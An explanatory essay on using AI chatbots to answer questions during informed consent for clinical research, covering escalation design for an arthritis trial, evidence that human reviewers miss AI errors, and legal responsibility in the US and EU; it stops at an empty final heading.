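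How much review a research team needs depends on what the chatbot replaces. Allen and colleagues set out five possibilities:

- The chatbot supplements the usual information sheet and conversation.
- It replaces the sheet, but a researcher still talks to the participant.
- It replaces the conversation, but the participant still gets the sheet.
- It replaces both.
- In a hybrid, a researcher first has a short conversation with the person, who then chooses the traditional process, the chatbot or both.

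They recommend the hybrid and think replacing both is unlikely to be acceptable in the medium term. They admit that the hybrid makes the most work for researchers and ethics committees, who have to prepare and review two consent processes.

In their version, the participant can sign on the same platform as the chat. The chatbot produces a personalised information sheet that includes anything the conversation didn't cover. It also writes a report for the researcher that lists the length of the chat, the number and kind of questions, the participant's main concerns and any signs of confusion or hesitation. The committee approves a basic script and the training data in advance, then audits a random sample of transcripts and reports.

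Allen and colleagues expect that people may at first have to check every conversation, which they recognise might cancel out the time saved. Researchers could later read a random sample, plus any conversations the model flags.

The flags are a sensible way to find people who are struggling, but a poor way to find people who have been misled. The arthritis patient believed the answer about changing clinics, said thank you and moved on, so his side of the transcript would look like that of someone who had understood everything. To find him, a reviewer has to compare the chatbot's answers with the information sheet.

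Participants may also sign too early, because they can do so on the platform and a follow-up conversation with a researcher is optional. Unless the team adds a rule to prevent it, they could sign before anyone has read the report, and perhaps before they have read the part of the personalised sheet that covers what the chat left out.

### A design for the arthritis trial

A single trial has far fewer conversations than a hospital portal. If 600 people consider the arthritis trial over a year of 250 working days and each asks six questions, the trial receives about 14 questions a day. The doctors in Guan's study handled 40 to 60 follow-up questions per shift, so one trial nurse with some protected time could read every conversation instead of only a sample.

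The assistant in this design answers immediately when the approved information sheet clearly contains the answer. It quotes the relevant sentence and marks the reply "not yet checked by the trial team". It holds back an answer and passes the question to a person when it detects one of these triggers:

| Trigger | Example | Recipient | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The documents are silent or disagree | "Can I have a flu jab halfway through?" | Trial nurse | End of the next working day |
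| The answer depends on the person's health | "Can I stay on my blood thinner?" | Trial doctor | End of the next working day |
| The person doubts an answer or repeats a question | "That's not what the nurse told me." | Trial nurse | End of the next working day |
| The person asks for advice or seems to feel pressure | "Will my consultant mind if I say no?" | A nurse outside the consultant's team | Two working days, by phone or in person |
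| The person asks for a human | "Can I talk to someone?" | Trial nurse | End of the next working day |
| The person reports urgent symptoms | "My chest feels tight." | Emergency services, with an alert to the doctor on call | Immediately |

Each recipient is a named person with a named deputy. With a shared inbox, which would be easier to set up, everyone might assume that somebody else was dealing with the question. If the recipient hasn't opened a question after four working hours, it also goes to the deputy. If the deadline passes, the trial's lead doctor gets a phone call, because another email could easily go unread too. A recipient who marks an answer as wrong can't close the question without sending a correction or passing it to someone who will. This would prevent the gap that left some of CataractBot's users waiting.

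Meanwhile, the patient sees a holding message:

"Maria Lopez, the trial nurse, will answer this by 5 p.m. tomorrow. You can call her sooner on the number below. You'll be able to sign the consent form once she has replied. You can say no to the trial at any time."

The message contains no provisional answer, because he might remember a guess about his blood thinner and forget that it was a guess. Only the name, number and deadline change, so the ethics committee can approve the wording in advance. The committee can also approve the documents and the list of triggers.

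The electronic consent form stays locked while a material question is open. The team decides beforehand which subjects count as material, starting with the Common Rule's list and adding payment. If the assistant can't tell whether a question is material, it treats the question as material. A question about where to park doesn't lock the form unless the person says the cost of parking would affect their decision to take part. If the person no longer wants an answer, the nurse can close the question after speaking to them and recording why.

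The form also stays locked until the nurse has read the whole transcript and checked the answers against the sheet. She might catch the false answer about changing clinics this way, since it wouldn't set off any trigger. She may miss some errors, so before he signs she also asks him to explain in his own words what will happen to his knee, how his treatment is chosen and what happens if he leaves. The same rule has to apply to paper forms, or a busy colleague could get round the lock by printing one.

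The lock applies only to saying yes. Anyone can decline or leave the trial without waiting for a reply. The nurse still reads the transcripts of people who decline, because a false answer may have led one of them to refuse.

This design will slow enrolment, and a few people may lose interest while they wait. A day's delay is acceptable in a 24-week arthritis trial, but the design would not work for a stroke trial that must enrol patients within hours. In that kind of trial, a member of staff should answer questions in person, and consent should not depend on a chatbot.

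Before the assistant opens to everyone, the nurse watches the first ten conversations live and corrects errors in a debrief, as AMIE's supervisors did. The team then pauses, reads all ten transcripts and adjusts the triggers.

The design also needs a fallback for outages. If the assistant goes down, its page shows the information sheet and the nurse's phone number. The form stays locked for anyone with an open question, even if the connection is lost. Every morning, the system emails the nurse and her deputy a list of open questions, so they have a recent copy to work from if the assistant or its database fails. If the outage lasts more than a working day, the nurse rings everyone on the list and completes the consent process without the assistant.

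A faulty document is harder to notice, because the assistant keeps working and its answers match the text. Each morning, the program sends the assistant 30 standard questions and compares the replies with the team's approved answers. This can reveal that someone has loaded an old version of the sheet, but not errors in the approved answers. Any member of the team can therefore switch off answers on a subject, such as payment, as soon as they suspect a mistake. Questions on that subject then go to the nurse. The system records which version of the sheet each reply came from, so she can find everyone who received an answer from the faulty version. Those who haven't signed can't do so until she has spoken to them, and she puts those who have already signed at the top of her call list.

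## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

In the design for the arthritis trial, an error that the triggers miss will be caught only if one nurse notices it in a transcript. She could easily overlook it. In the experiment most similar to her task, doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors that researchers had planted in AI-drafted replies to patients.

### Four planted errors

Biro and colleagues published that experiment in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

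- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. Only five caught the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts. On average, a physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Even so, 90% of the physicians said afterwards that they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use.

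Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unchanged. Another four to eight must have edited the draft but left the error in. Hospitals can easily count edits from their software logs, but a physician may edit a draft without checking it.

The physicians may have been less careful than usual because the patients were fictitious, or more careful because they knew researchers would look at their work. Four errors are too few to show which kinds people miss most. About 22% of the drafts were faulty, probably a much higher share than a good tool produces today. Reviewers who see fewer errors may become less alert, and Biro and colleagues suggest that this happened even in their experiment, because most drafts were sound.

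None of the four errors concerned consent. A doctor can recognise ketoacidosis from general medical knowledge, but a reviewer has to remember or look up what a particular trial pays for each visit.

### How a draft or a suggestion influences a doctor

An AI draft also affects what doctors write when they do edit it. In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six radiation oncologists answered invented questions from 100 cancer patients and then edited GPT-4's replies to the same questions. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, reports that the edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies the doctors had written themselves.

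The oncologists judged that 58.3% of the drafts could go out unedited and that 7.1% could put a patient at risk, usually because the draft did not tell the patient urgently enough to seek care. Chen and colleagues planted no errors, so the 7.1% includes only the drafts the doctors noticed were dangerous. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones probably write fewer dangerous drafts, but there is no obvious reason a better draft would influence its editor less.

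*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Qazi and colleagues measured it in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

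Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9% and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed recommendations contained errors in only three. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, they lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the cases where they appeared.

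The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did make this comparison. Correct AI advice greatly improved their diagnoses, but wrong advice made their diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were with no AI advice.

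Experience gives reviewers some protection against AI errors, but even very experienced reviewers can be misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

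### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer may mistake an LLM's fluent writing for knowledge. The oncologists in Chen's study believed a human had written 31% of GPT-4's replies. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that confident language worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, an article on liability for medical AI, lists high workload, complex tasks and time pressure among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. Biro and colleagues suggest that doctors may be so overstretched that they welcome any technology that promises relief, despite its risks.

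*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking tools, points out that omissions leave nothing on the page to notice. However, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as plain errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The experiment had only four errors, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

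The evidence that AI reviewers have trouble detecting omissions is much stronger. Fox and colleagues, a team that includes staff of the AI-evaluation company Composo, tested eight versions of an AI judge on pairs of clinical notes in which one note was sound and the other contained a single error. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. If an AI judge decides which answers a nurse reads, it will mostly send her answers with false statements, and many answers with omissions will never reach her.

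Some omissions matter very little. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions, but physicians writing by hand left out the same items 58% of the time. A reviewer therefore needs to know which missing facts are material.

A reviewer who doesn't know the study document has a further disadvantage. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong answers more often. A nurse covering for a colleague may know a lot about arthritis but not know that participants who leave this trial keep their payments.

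Review can work very well when the reviewer knows the facts. *For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. People who review such notes can often compare the text with what they said or did. In the emergency department study, one draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the description, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

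### How many errors are left?

A correction protects a patient only if the error reaches a reviewer, the reviewer corrects it, and the correction arrives before the patient decides. The expected number of errors left is therefore:

errors left = N × e × (1 − r × d × c)

Here N is the number of answers and e is the share that contain a material error. Of those errors, r is the share that reach a reviewer. Of the errors that reach a reviewer, d is the share that the reviewer corrects, and c is the share of those corrections that arrive in time.

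Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 2% contain a material error, which makes 20 errors. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Arrangement | r | d | c | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | – | – | 20 |
| Quick review of every answer | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 14 |
| Careful review of selected answers | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | About 10 |
| The same, but half the corrections come too late | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | About 15 |

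The 0.3 share of errors caught by quick review is close to what the physicians in Biro's study achieved. The 0.8 share for careful review is an assumption that no study of consent answers yet supports. If it is right, careful review of selected answers leaves fewer errors than quick review of all answers when the selected answers contain more than 37.5% of the errors (0.3 ÷ 0.8).

The last row shows how much delay can weaken review. If a person approves every answer before the patient sees it, c is 1 by design. If answers are released immediately, c depends on how soon someone reviews them and how soon the patient decides.

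Choosing which answers to review is difficult. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians found errors in 57 of 100 AI-drafted messages, while one automated checker flagged 43 and another flagged 36. If every flagged message was among the 57, the checkers caught 75% and 63% of the faulty ones. The true shares were probably lower, because the checkers flagged the wording of far more messages than the physicians did.

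A team also has to measure d on the errors that reach its reviewers. If its triggers select mostly obvious errors, the reviewers will correct nearly all of them and d will be high, while subtle errors remain in the answers that nobody reads. The formula assumes that reviewers add no errors, although some of CataractBot's doctors contradicted one another about aftercare.

Reviewers may also make the same mistakes as the chatbot. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue that a second check helps only to the extent that it fails on different cases from the first. In their invented example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and a model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%. In the arthritis trial, an ambiguous sentence about payments might mislead both the chatbot and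 the nurse, who would then confidently approve the false answer.

### What helps reviewers

An obvious remedy is to show the reviewer the source passage beside the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested something similar with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw an AI tool's answer with the passages it cited, and judged whether each passage supported that answer. The physicians could then change their own answers, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

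The passages were much less helpful when the tool was wrong. When physicians who had started with the right answer saw no support in the passages for the tool's wrong one, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a passage supported the wrong answer, they kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and no group saw the tool's answers without passages, so the experiment can't show that the passages caused physicians to give up right answers. But a passage on the right subject can easily look like proof. If the chatbot wrongly tells the arthritis patient that leaving the trial means changing clinics, and cites the paragraph on when the company can remove someone from the trial, a hurried nurse may accept the answer.

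The reviewer should therefore see the whole section of the information sheet, with a prompt on her screen to check whether the sheet states the answer. Chanda and colleagues similarly suggest testing tools that indicate whether a source proves an answer or only covers the same subject.

Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's. For a consent question, the nurse would answer from the sheet and then open the chatbot's reply. This probably helps, but Chanda's physicians also answered first and still abandoned a correct answer in 15 of those 23 cases. Recording the first answer also lets software detect when the two answers differ and send the question to a colleague, who should give an opinion without seeing either.

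The nurse has a second chance to catch an error when she questions the patient before he signs. If, again for illustration, reading the transcript catches 30% of errors and the conversation catches half of the rest, together they catch 65%. The conversation won't help if the nurse believes the false answer herself.

Warnings about particular answers are better supported by evidence than most remedies. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other LLMs. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95%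 confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. A consent tool could put a similar light beside each answer in the nurse's queue. But AI judges are poor at spotting omissions, so a green light could make the nurse less likely to look for them.

#### Checklists

General reminders to think again have a poor record. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which *cognitive forcing*, which prompts people to stop and question their first impression, did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students.

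Checking notes against a list of specific facts is more promising, although the best evidence comes from tests of AI systems rather than human reviewers. Fox and colleagues had an AI system list the facts from a consultation and then look for each one in the note. It flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission, missing about three-quarters of them, and wrongly flagged 2.7% of sound notes. The best of the ordinary scoring judges flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of sound notes.

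Software can also suggest omissions for a person to confirm. *OmitEHR* (2026) tested a tool that ranks the likeliest omissions in AI-written hospital summaries. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten, but both confirmed only 2.8. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians reviewed summaries with and without software flagging possible omissions, and all three spotted more real omissions themselves with the flags on screen. This evidence is preliminary because only three clinicians took part.

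The nurse could use the same short lists of required facts that a research team might write for an AI judge. The team could test the lists by giving some reviewers both the lists and the transcripts, and others only the transcripts.

#### Test errors and protected time

Biro, Qazi and their colleagues planted errors to measure how well doctors review AI output. A research team could estimate d for its own staff the same way, by adding altered transcripts to the nurse's queue while making sure that no patient receives the false answers. The team would need to plant a fair number of errors to get a precise estimate. If the nurse catches 6 of 20, her true rate could be from about 15% to 52%. If she catches 30 of 100, the range narrows to about 22% to 40%.

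Regular tests might also keep reviewers alert by showing them errors more often, but neither experiment examined this. The nurse should know about the tests, and the team should use the results to improve the sheet, the screen or the schedule. If she thinks a poor score will count against her, she may start flagging everything.

Protected time is sensible because time pressure makes automation bias more likely, but it is unlikely to be enough. The physicians in Qazi's study had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case, far more than a typical patient message gets, and the errors still misled many of them. Protected time will help more if the nurse uses it to compare each answer with the sheet.

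### Does careful review cancel the time saved?

Careful review of AI-drafted replies to patient messages could easily use up the time the drafts save. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds a message, and notes that the mental effort of reviewing drafts may offset it. A nurse who spent an extra half-minute checking each draft would lose time overall. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and finds that clinicians in live pilots rarely used the drafts, nearly always had to edit them, and did not consistently save time.

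Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much editing clinicians would do on draft replies. They used 146,000 conversations from the patient portal of a health system in the United States. Clinicians wrote the replies in these conversations, although Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes the portal as one that uses AI to draft replies. The researchers used about 144,000 of the conversations as training material and built their tests from the remaining 2,000, plus new replies that they paid clinicians to write.

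In one study, researchers used a model to compare AI drafts with clinicians' replies and estimate what a clinician would add or delete. They estimated that the best drafting models would have reduced the editing by about 25%, but they did not time any clinicians. Much of the remaining editing had little to do with errors. Using one clinician's reply as the draft for another reduced the editing by only 24%, because clinicians differ in style and judgement.

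Some faults, such as a missing question, take more than a quick edit to fix. Dartmouth gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on a reflux drug who wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require some adjustment in diet. A physician removed this and asked instead whether she might be pregnant. In Seegmiller's tests, only 2% of drafts from models without special instructions or training asked about symptoms, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. To notice a missing question, the reviewer has to think through the patient's problem from the start, which is most of the work of answering.

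Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says colleagues report that drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages. But he thinks that editing a draft may take longer than writing from scratch if three-quarters of the text needs changing.

AI is better suited to consent questions about a single trial, because many of the answers are in one short document. Suppose a nurse needs five minutes to find and write an answer, and two minutes to check the chatbot's answer against the document. With 14 questions a day, writing the answers would take her 70 minutes and checking them 28. She saves no time if she writes her own answer to every question first, so she should do that only for subjects where an error would do the most harm, such as risks and withdrawal.

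A hospital chatbot that gives 1,000 answers a day is much harder to check. At two minutes each, review would take 33 hours of staff time a day. With about eight hours, staff could either glance at every answer for 30 seconds or spend five minutes on each of 100. If a glance catches 30% of errors and a careful check catches 80%, the careful checks would catch more errors overall only if those 100 answers contained more than 37.5% of all the errors. The triggers that select answers for review would therefore have to find errors at nearly four times the rate of random selection.

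If the hospital can't find eight hours or triggers that good, it should let the chatbot answer fewer kinds of question. A hurried review can also do harm if the tool then marks the answer as verified. At a catch rate of 30%, seven in ten false answers would reach patients marked as verified, and patients would have more reason to believe them than if nobody had reviewed them.

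## Who is responsible for a wrong answer, and what must follow it?

Even a nurse who reads every transcript will miss some false answers, and some of the people who received them will sign the consent form. The ethics committee, the developer and the nurse could each argue that someone else should have caught the error. The committee approved the trial before the tool gave the answer, the developer may never have seen the information sheet, and the nurse may have had only two minutes to check the reply.

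### What an ethics committee can approve

A committee can approve the wording of an information sheet, but it cannot approve in advance the roughly 3,600 answers a year that the arthritis trial's assistant will generate. Allen and colleagues conclude that most countries would probably need to change their laws before researchers could use LLMs in consent.

That may be too pessimistic for an assistant that only answers questions alongside an approved sheet and a human conversation, since researchers' replies aren't scripted either. In 2016, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials, and the office that oversees the Common Rule published joint guidance on electronic consent. Under this guidance, researchers should show the committee all the forms, videos and web pages that participants will see. Participants can ask questions by phone, message or live chat, but the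 guidance assumes that a member of the study team will answer.

Newer guidance doesn't settle the matter. ICH E6(R3), the 2025 version of the international standard for running drug trials, allows interactive ways of informing participants. It requires committee approval of the consent materials and process, but doesn't explain how to approve answers that a program composes during a conversation. It leaves the investigator, who runs the trial at a site, responsible for tasks that others carry out. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug development covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, so it doesn't help with consent.

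The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation is stricter about the conversation before consent. A qualified member of the research team must interview each participant and check during the interview that they have understood. A chatbot can therefore supplement the interview in a European drug trial but can't replace it.

Since a committee can't approve every answer, it could approve the conditions under which the assistant produces them:

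- the source documents, the model version and the model's instructions
- the subjects it may answer and those it must pass to a person
- the test questions, the scoring rules and the highest acceptable rate of material errors
- an audit plan, including the result that would make the team switch the assistant off

Kusterbeck quotes two specialists whose questions fit this approach. Lindsay McNair, a research consultant, would ask where a tool gets its information. Adrian Zai would ask who reviews AI-written consent forms before participants see them, how the team corrects discrepancies, and whether participants can reach a human researcher. When a chatbot answers immediately, nobody reviews the text first, so the team has to rely more on the test results and the audit.

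Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose that institutions write a "Validity Case" for AI systems whose claims affect people's lives. The institution states the claim, the evidence for it and the limits of its use, and says in advance what it will do if the evidence fails, such as narrowing that use or reviewing decisions already made. For the arthritis trial, the claim might be that fewer than 1% of the assistant's answers contain a material error.

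Supporting that claim would take about 300 checked answers without a material error. If a team checks n answers and finds no material errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. An assistant with a true rate of 1% would still give 36 materially false or incomplete answers a year, so the committee should also approve a plan for dealing with them.

The Common Rule gives committees authority to observe the consent process, or have someone else do so, which is a reasonable basis for auditing transcripts. Suppose the committee reads 50 transcripts containing 300 answers, and 1% of the answers are wrong. If its auditors notice only 30% of errors, the chance that they find none is:

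(1 − 0.01 × 0.3)³⁰⁰ ≈ 41%

A clean audit therefore means little unless the auditors carefully compare each answer with the sheet.

The approval should also name the exact model. Researchers generally need a committee's permission before they change an approved study, and a new model can change thousands of answers at once. If the developer withdraws the approved version, the team should pause the assistant until they have tested the replacement.

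### California's notice and the exemption for review

A California law, *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (California Legislature, 2024), applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their clinical information. Each message must state that AI generated it and explain how to contact a human. An online chat must display this notice throughout, and an audio message or call must include it at the start and the end. These duties began on 1 January 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025).

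The notice is unnecessary if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law doesn't say when the provider must do this, but Morgan Lewis' *California law requiring disclaimers by healthcare providers using GenAI will affect providers* (2024) interprets it as requiring review before the message is sent. This is the sensible reading, since a notice is of little use to someone who has already acted on the message. A system like CataractBot, which answers first and has doctors verify later, would therefore need to include the notice with its first answer.

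The law also doesn't specify how careful the review must be. Doctors in Biro's experiment missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, so a hurried reviewer could easily remove the warning from a message without correcting the error.

The law also leaves out many of the errors that matter for consent. It covers information about a patient's health status but excludes administrative matters such as appointments and billing. It clearly covers "You can stay on your blood thinner", but probably not a false statement that the arthritis patient must repay his visit money, even though that could keep him in the trial. The law also doesn't apply to a general chatbot that he uses at home. A trial coordinator without a health care licence can't provide the review that removes the need for a notice.

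A second California law was signed on 30 September 2026. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), bars hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence. Most California laws signed this year take effect in January 2027. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) notes that only a licensed human may practise medicine in the state anyway, though doctors may use AI as a tool.

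AB 1979 allows communication that involves no professional judgement, including helping patients find information they ask for. An assistant can therefore probably quote the information sheet, but it might not be allowed to tell a patient that he would do better with surgery than with physiotherapy. The law doesn't specify whether obtaining consent is a clinical function that requires a licence.

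### The EU AI Act

In the EU, developers and hospitals still have legal duties when a clinician reviews an AI system's output. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Hospitals that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

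A consent chatbot will often fall outside these rules, because a system can become high-risk in only two ways. The first is to have a use listed in the Act, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, but the list does not include answering questions about a consent form.

The second way applies to regulated products and has two conditions, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The AI must be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. The product must also require assessment by an outside body before its maker can sell it.

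According to DORDA's *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI*, software is a medical device if it serves a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or supporting treatment decisions. A chatbot that explains an information sheet probably doesn't qualify. If its maker advertises that it helps patients choose between surgery and tablets, it probably does, and it would normally need outside assessment.

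The law firm Osborne Clarke warns developers in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) that loosely worded marketing can bring a tool into the high-risk category, whatever they call it internally. It adds that a clinician's review does not take a listed use out of that category. In California, by contrast, such a review can remove the duty to warn.

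The oversight duty does not yet apply, even to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed its start from August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Osborne Clarke applies the later date to every system classed as high-risk through the product route, so it should also cover a chatbot that is itself a medical device.

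Article 50 of the Act requires developers of consent chatbots, whether or not the chatbots are high-risk, to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The man with arthritis would therefore know that a program had answered him, but not whether the answer was true.

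### The FDA and software that advises patients

American device law also depends on what the software is for. A 2016 statute exempts some software that supports medical decisions, but only if it is meant for health professionals who can check the basis of its recommendations for themselves. Software that gives the same recommendation to a patient doesn't qualify. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but the agency can't extend the exemption to software for patients because the limit is in the statute.

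A patient chatbot that doesn't qualify for the exemption is a device only if it is also intended for a purpose such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In its 2022 guidance on medical apps, the FDA treats general patient education as outside the definition. Its examples include software that gives patients information about an upcoming procedure or helps them contact the investigators of a suitable trial. An assistant that explains the arthritis trial is close to these examples. If it also tells the man whether to keep taking his blood thinner, the FDA could reasonably regard it as a device.

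The design described earlier, which sends questions about a person's own health to the trial doctor, would therefore have a legal advantage as well as a medical one. The assistant would be less likely to count as a medical device in the United States or the EU, and less likely to perform a licensed function in California.

The FDA can examine consent in a drug trial even if the chatbot is not a medical device. Its rules make the investigator responsible for obtaining each participant's consent, and its inspectors can check how it was obtained. Much of the detail in these rules resembles the Common Rule, which mainly covers research that the federal government funds or conducts.

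### Who should answer for the error?

Allen and colleagues want researchers to remain as accountable as they would be if they had explained the study themselves, even if the LLM "goes awry". British guidance quoted in *Consent-GPT* sets a similar rule for doctors who ask a colleague to obtain consent. The doctor is still responsible for making sure, before treatment, that the patient has had the necessary information and has agreed. The doctor must also choose someone who is trained, knows the procedure and agrees to refer difficult questions. A chatbot can't agree to refer questions, so its developers have to build the referrals in and the doctor has to check that they work.

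This position gives the participant an identifiable person to turn to. It might also discourage researchers from using the technology, but Allen and colleagues reply that a tool shouldn't be used if researchers have good reason to distrust it. That reply is less convincing for a tool that has passed its tests. A researcher may have strong evidence that 99% of its answers are sound but no way of knowing which of the others will mislead someone. She should still have to correct the error, but having that duty doesn't mean she was careless.

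Allen and colleagues would also hold developers responsible for design faults and malfunctions, and expect the ethics committee to make sure the overall process works. Dividing responsibility this way requires someone to find out what caused the error.

| What went wrong | Who was best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| Someone loaded another study's payment policy | The research team |
| The model had the right sheet but invented a repayment rule | The developer, and the team if it skipped the agreed tests |
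| The developer changed the model without notice | The developer |
| The drug company tuned the assistant to raise enrolment | The drug company |
| The committee approved the assistant without seeing test results | The committee and the team |

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as reproduced by Public.Law, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that it did so autonomously. They may still argue that another person shares the fault, so the developer and the hospital could blame each other while the participant waits for the dispute to be settled.

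No-fault compensation is meant to avoid that wait. Allen and colleagues suggest a scheme could pay participants, at least at first, without establishing who was to blame. Those running it could then use the rate and type of errors to decide who should be accountable. The scheme would be particularly useful while courts have little experience with such cases.

A no-fault scheme would still need evidence that the error caused a loss. If the arthritis patient stayed in the trial for eight weeks because he feared a debt, and suffered no side effects, it is hard to say how much he should receive. The scheme could also weaken the incentive to prevent errors if every developer paid the same contribution. Linking contributions to each tool's error record would help, provided developers didn't respond by hiding errors.

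The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation already requires member states to have systems for compensating participants for damage from a trial. The Common Rule only requires researchers to tell participants in riskier studies whether compensation is available, but it prohibits consent forms that make participants give up legal rights. A form can therefore warn that the chatbot may be wrong, but it can't require participants to waive negligence claims over its answers.

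### Blaming the reviewer

The easiest person to blame for a wrong answer is often the nurse who reviewed and approved it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash, except that here a person absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over.

California legislators tried to limit this kind of blame in 2026. Their bill, described in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that they were no longer liable because a health worker had failed to override an AI system. It would also have barred hospitals from punishing workers solely for overriding the system or relying on it. National Nurses United, whose California affiliate sponsored the bill, argued that companies should not be able to scapegoat a worker who had used the tool. The California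 Hospital Association opposed the bill in *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), arguing that health professionals keep full oversight of care. The governor vetoed the bill on 30 September.

"Full oversight" fairly describes a clinician who has the time, information and authority to disagree with the AI, but not a nurse who has 30 seconds for each answer. But the bill would have done little for the nurse in the arthritis trial, because it excluded most patient education. Even under the bill, defendants could have argued that the worker shared the fault.

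A fairer way to judge the nurse is to give the same transcript, mixed in with ordinary ones, to several competent colleagues working under the same conditions. They mustn't know which transcript contains the error, or they will check it more closely than she had reason to. If most of them miss the error too, the team should change the screen, the checklist or the workload. If nearly all of them catch it, the team can reasonably ask why she didn't, though she may still have a good explanation.

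### After a false answer

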